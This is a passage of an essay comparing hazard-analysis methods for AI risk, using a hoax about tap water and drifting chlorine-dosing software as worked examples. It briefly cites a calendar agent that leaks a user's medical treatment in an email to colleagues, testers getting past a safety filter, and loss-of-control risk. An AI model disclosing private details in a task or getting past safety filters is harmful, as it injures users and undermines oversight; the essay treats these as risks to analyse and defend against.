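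The codes are less reliable than they look in a table. One could call the rumour non-linear, since frightened residents pass it on to each other. Chin codes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the paper's main text but as "competent" and "first-order" in its summary. Chin also codes chemical and biological weapons as having an internal reach, although most of the victims would have had no part in making or using them. The table follows Chin's definition of reach instead of that coding. If one author has trouble coding consistently, two analysts will probably disagree fairly often.

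A long code can also fail to separate very different hazards. Chin gives chemical, biological and nuclear weapons the same values as cyberattacks on every dimension except entity.

### Following a hazard to the harm

Chin supplements the codes with pathways. In the cyberattack pathway, a developer builds and releases a model that is good at hacking, and someone malicious then uses it to damage critical infrastructure or disrupt a supply chain. A defence could limit the model's abilities, strengthen the target's security or reduce the damage afterwards. Limiting the model's abilities has a drawback, because they also help people to defend their computers.

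A pathway for the rumour case would have more steps, each with its own possible defence:

1. Someone asks a language model to write the messages. The developer can train the model to refuse.
2. The messages spread. The platform can slow them down or remove them.
3. Residents believe them. The water company can publish test results.
4. Residents stop drinking tap water. The city can send tankers of safe water.
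5. Some drink from the river and fall ill. Health workers can hand out purification tablets and treat dehydration.

The tankers would be a physical defence against an informational hazard, because they would protect people who still believed the rumour. A company that left the rumour to its press office might never think of using them. The arsenic warnings in Bangladesh showed that a great deal can depend on what else people have to drink.

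In the treatment case, if the minimum dose and the alarm both fail, the last defence is a message from the company telling residents to boil their water. That works only if residents believe the company, so a rumour in March could make a chlorine fault in June more deadly. This connection is easy to see when both pathways are on the same page, but two separate lists of hazards would leave it out.

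Each of Chin's pathways covers a single scenario, and Chin acknowledges that other routes to the same harm may exist. Chin also doesn't estimate how likely or severe any of the pathways is.

### Putting numbers on the steps

Probabilistic risk assessment adds estimates of how likely failures are. Engineers used it for the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to calculate how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor's core. It is harder to apply to AI because nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates that can be combined, as engineers can with a power grid's transformers and breakers.

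Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from a system's features. These include what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to, along with the parts of society and nature that it could damage. The assessor takes one feature at a time and asks what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same. She considers both what the AI might do too well and what it might do badly. She then writes out a pathway, working forwards from the feature or backwards from the harm, and estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it. A simple case of misuse has three steps:

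P(harm) = P(the AI has the ability) × P(someone misuses it, if it does) × P(harm follows, if they do)

The numbers come from tests, records of similar events, simulations or expert judgement. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, that is partial evidence about one step. When assessors' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasons and estimate again, and the final result uses the highest remaining estimate.

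The answers go into broad bands for likelihood and severity. The six severity bands begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Most of these boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55 and so on). The scale is convenient but isn't based on data about AI. A table then converts each combination of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

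Here is how the method might rate the two water cases, using invented probabilities for one year.

| | Rumour case | Treatment case |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Someone spreads the hoax: 10% | The software drifts far enough to lower the dose: 20% |
| Second step | Many residents switch to river water: 10% | The alarm and the staff miss it: 5% |
| Third step | Between 20 and 700 people die: 5% | Between 20 and 700 people die: 2% |
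| All three | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| Risk level | 3 | 3 |

On these figures the two hazards are about equally serious, which we couldn't learn from their channels alone. The calculation also helps the city choose a defence. Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the total, so the city can look for the one that is cheapest to halve. For the rumour, that might be the probability of the third step, which tankers of safe water could reduce. For the treatment plant, it might be the probability of the second step, which another gauge could reduce.

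The weakness is that the probabilities are made up. If each of the three figures for the rumour could be three times higher or lower, the chance of disaster could be anywhere from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 74, and the risk level anywhere from 2 to 5. The water company could narrow the range for the treatment case by checking how often its alarms have failed, but it would have much less data for the hoax.

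There is even less to go on for loss of control. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered and rejected this kind of modelling in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, noting that there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of how AI systems are inclined to behave. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible, but think a rough estimate with written reasons is better than calling something "plausible". Their argument is a good one in the water plant case, but for loss of control the written reasons are probably more useful than the estimate itself.

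The method's summary reports only the highest risk level among the scenarios, so ten scenarios at level 5 look the same as one. Adding a scenario can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a thorough team will tend to report a higher risk than a less thorough team assessing the same AI. One severity band runs from 700 to 40,000 deaths, so Cox's criticism that risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating applies here too.

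### Looking for unsafe commands

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which nothing breaks. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions or poor control among parts that are each working as designed. STPA therefore examines commands instead of broken parts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

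1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what the commands act on, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why that could happen, for example because of a false reading or a slow decision.

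In STPA, a controller can be a person, a team or a machine. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) notes that this family of methods covers humans and their social environment as well as physical equipment, so we can use it on both water cases. In the treatment case, the software sets the chlorine dose, while in the rumour case, the water company's main command is a notice to the public.

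| How the command could be unsafe | Chlorine dose | Public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No chlorine goes in | The company never denies the rumour |
| Wrong | The dose is too low for dirty river water | The company says the water is safe before testing it |
| Badly timed | The dose rises after the bad water has left the plant | The denial comes after residents have switched to the river |
| Too long or too short | The extra dose stops before the pollution has passed | A warning stays up for weeks and residents start to ignore it |

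The fourth stage is to work out why the denial might come too late. Drinking is a tiny share of household water use, so if everyone stopped drinking from the tap, the plant's flow readings would hardly change and the control room would have no sign that anything was wrong. The first signs would probably appear in clinics and in shops that ran out of bottled water, neither of which normally reports to the water company. A phone line between the clinics and the company would be a cheap defence in both this case and the treatment case.

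Residents are also controllers, since each of them decides what to drink based on information about the water. In the rumour case, they have false information and no independent way to check it. The drifting software in the treatment case has the same problem. A second chlorine gauge at the plant would provide a check for the software, and an independent laboratory that publishes daily results would provide one for residents. The two-channel division hides this similarity by putting the cases in opposite categories. STPA shows the similarity but still distinguishes the cases by their controllers, which matters because a press release can reassure residents but can't correct software.

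### What has STPA found in AI systems?

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. The team divided the drone's flight into phases, asked how its attempts to avoid obstacles could be unsafe, and then tested it in increasingly strong wind. It got past a tree every time in still air, in 95% of attempts in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55% at 9 metres per second. When it failed, it had usually steered too little or too much. The team concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second.

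That limit looks generous, because each test seems to have used 20 flights. A 95% success rate then means one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25%. A simple wind test might have found the same weakness without STPA. The team also retrained the drone in stronger wind but left the results for a later paper, so we don't know whether the analysis led to a safer drone.

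*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that manages a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. Reading the calendar and sending email are each harmless alone, but combining them causes harm. The two-channel division has no clear place for this harm because no equipment moves and nobody is deceived.

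Doshi and colleagues derived from their analysis a rule that an email must not contain details that should be kept from its recipient. They then used software to check every possible sequence of actions, up to a set length, in a mathematical model of the agent. Their rules prevented all the leaks that were possible without them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is a stronger result than a test in which the agent behaves well, but it applies only to the model. A real calendar would also need correct labels for what is private, and a program outside the agent to enforce the rule.

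*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA to programs that turn text into images. It examined four commands used in preparing training data and found 22 ways they could be unsafe. For example, the ethics team might tell the product team which data to filter out when there is no longer time to build the filter. The cause is how the company works, and testing the finished program might not reveal it.

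### Testing the alternatives as strictly

Sorting a hazard by channel takes about a minute. In Rismani and colleagues' study, by contrast, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each part of the process, and the team calls the result a proof of concept, not a full analysis. A proper study takes much longer. In a Google pilot cited by Mylius, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service.

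AI could do some of the hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest ways commands might go wrong, but they warn that this can skew which possibilities analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out STPA, and finds new hazards, such as a report being emailed before anyone has fixed its errors.

The work also grows quickly with the size of the system. For a plant with 30 commands, analysts would have to answer 120 questions in the third stage alone. Probabilistic risk assessment has a similar problem when features interact, because 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend looking at known and imagined threats for the larger groups instead of checking every group. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the dependence on familiar examples that the method was meant to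 avoid.

Experts will disagree about the results too. Carlucci and colleagues say different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They argue that STPA still relies on judgement but makes that judgement possible to check. They also decline to rank the hazards they found, because public information doesn't support estimates of likelihood or severity. A water company with money for one repair would therefore have to choose from a long list without a ranking.

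The main test of these methods is whether they improve decisions. The best comparison here is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), in which 21 students, divided into three groups, analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA produced more software safety requirements than fault trees or failure mode and effects analysis, which looks at how each part could fail, but it took longer. The experiment only counted requirements, and having more of them doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

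The Google pilot comes closer to measuring accidents. According to the paper on the pilot, finding the defects by doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." But a defect's importance is easier to see after it has caused trouble, and the pilot had no comparison group.

Probabilistic risk assessment for AI has even less evidence to support it. Outside experts liked its way of dividing scenarios into steps, but in 2025 the tool was still an early version in its first user tests. Wisakanto and colleagues hope that the tool's records will allow later studies of whether assessors agree.

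A fair trial would give several water companies the same budget and randomly assign each one a method, with a simple list under two headings as one of the methods. Independent engineers could then stage a fake rumour and a faulty sensor in a drill and measure how quickly each company responded. Until someone runs such a trial, the main argument for the more elaborate methods is that they help people find useful defences, such as the tankers and the phone line to the clinics, though an experienced engineer might have thought of those anyway.

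### Keeping the channel as one label

The two channels can be kept alongside any of these alternatives. The hoaxer and the saboteur had identical codes on Chin's seven dimensions, and only the channel distinguished them. The channel is also easier to record than almost anything else in these methods.

A practical form could ask for the channel along with a few other facts:

- what the hazard acts on first (a person, a machine or data), and what it acts on next
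- whether somebody intended it
- what harm could result
- who could stop it at each step
- how likely it is, in broad bands, with "unknown" as an allowed answer

The first question allows more than one answer, so a cloned voice that persuades an operator to switch off an alarm would be recorded as "person, then machine". Stolen medical records would be recorded as "data". Job loss would still fit badly, so the form should have room for a written description.

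Filling in the form might take ten minutes, and most hazards would need nothing more. A company could use STPA only for systems in which a bad command could injure people, and make numerical estimates only for steps on which it has records. The water company would then apply STPA to its dosing system and to the way it issues public notices. It would estimate how likely its alarms are to fail, but probably not how likely a hoax is to arrive.
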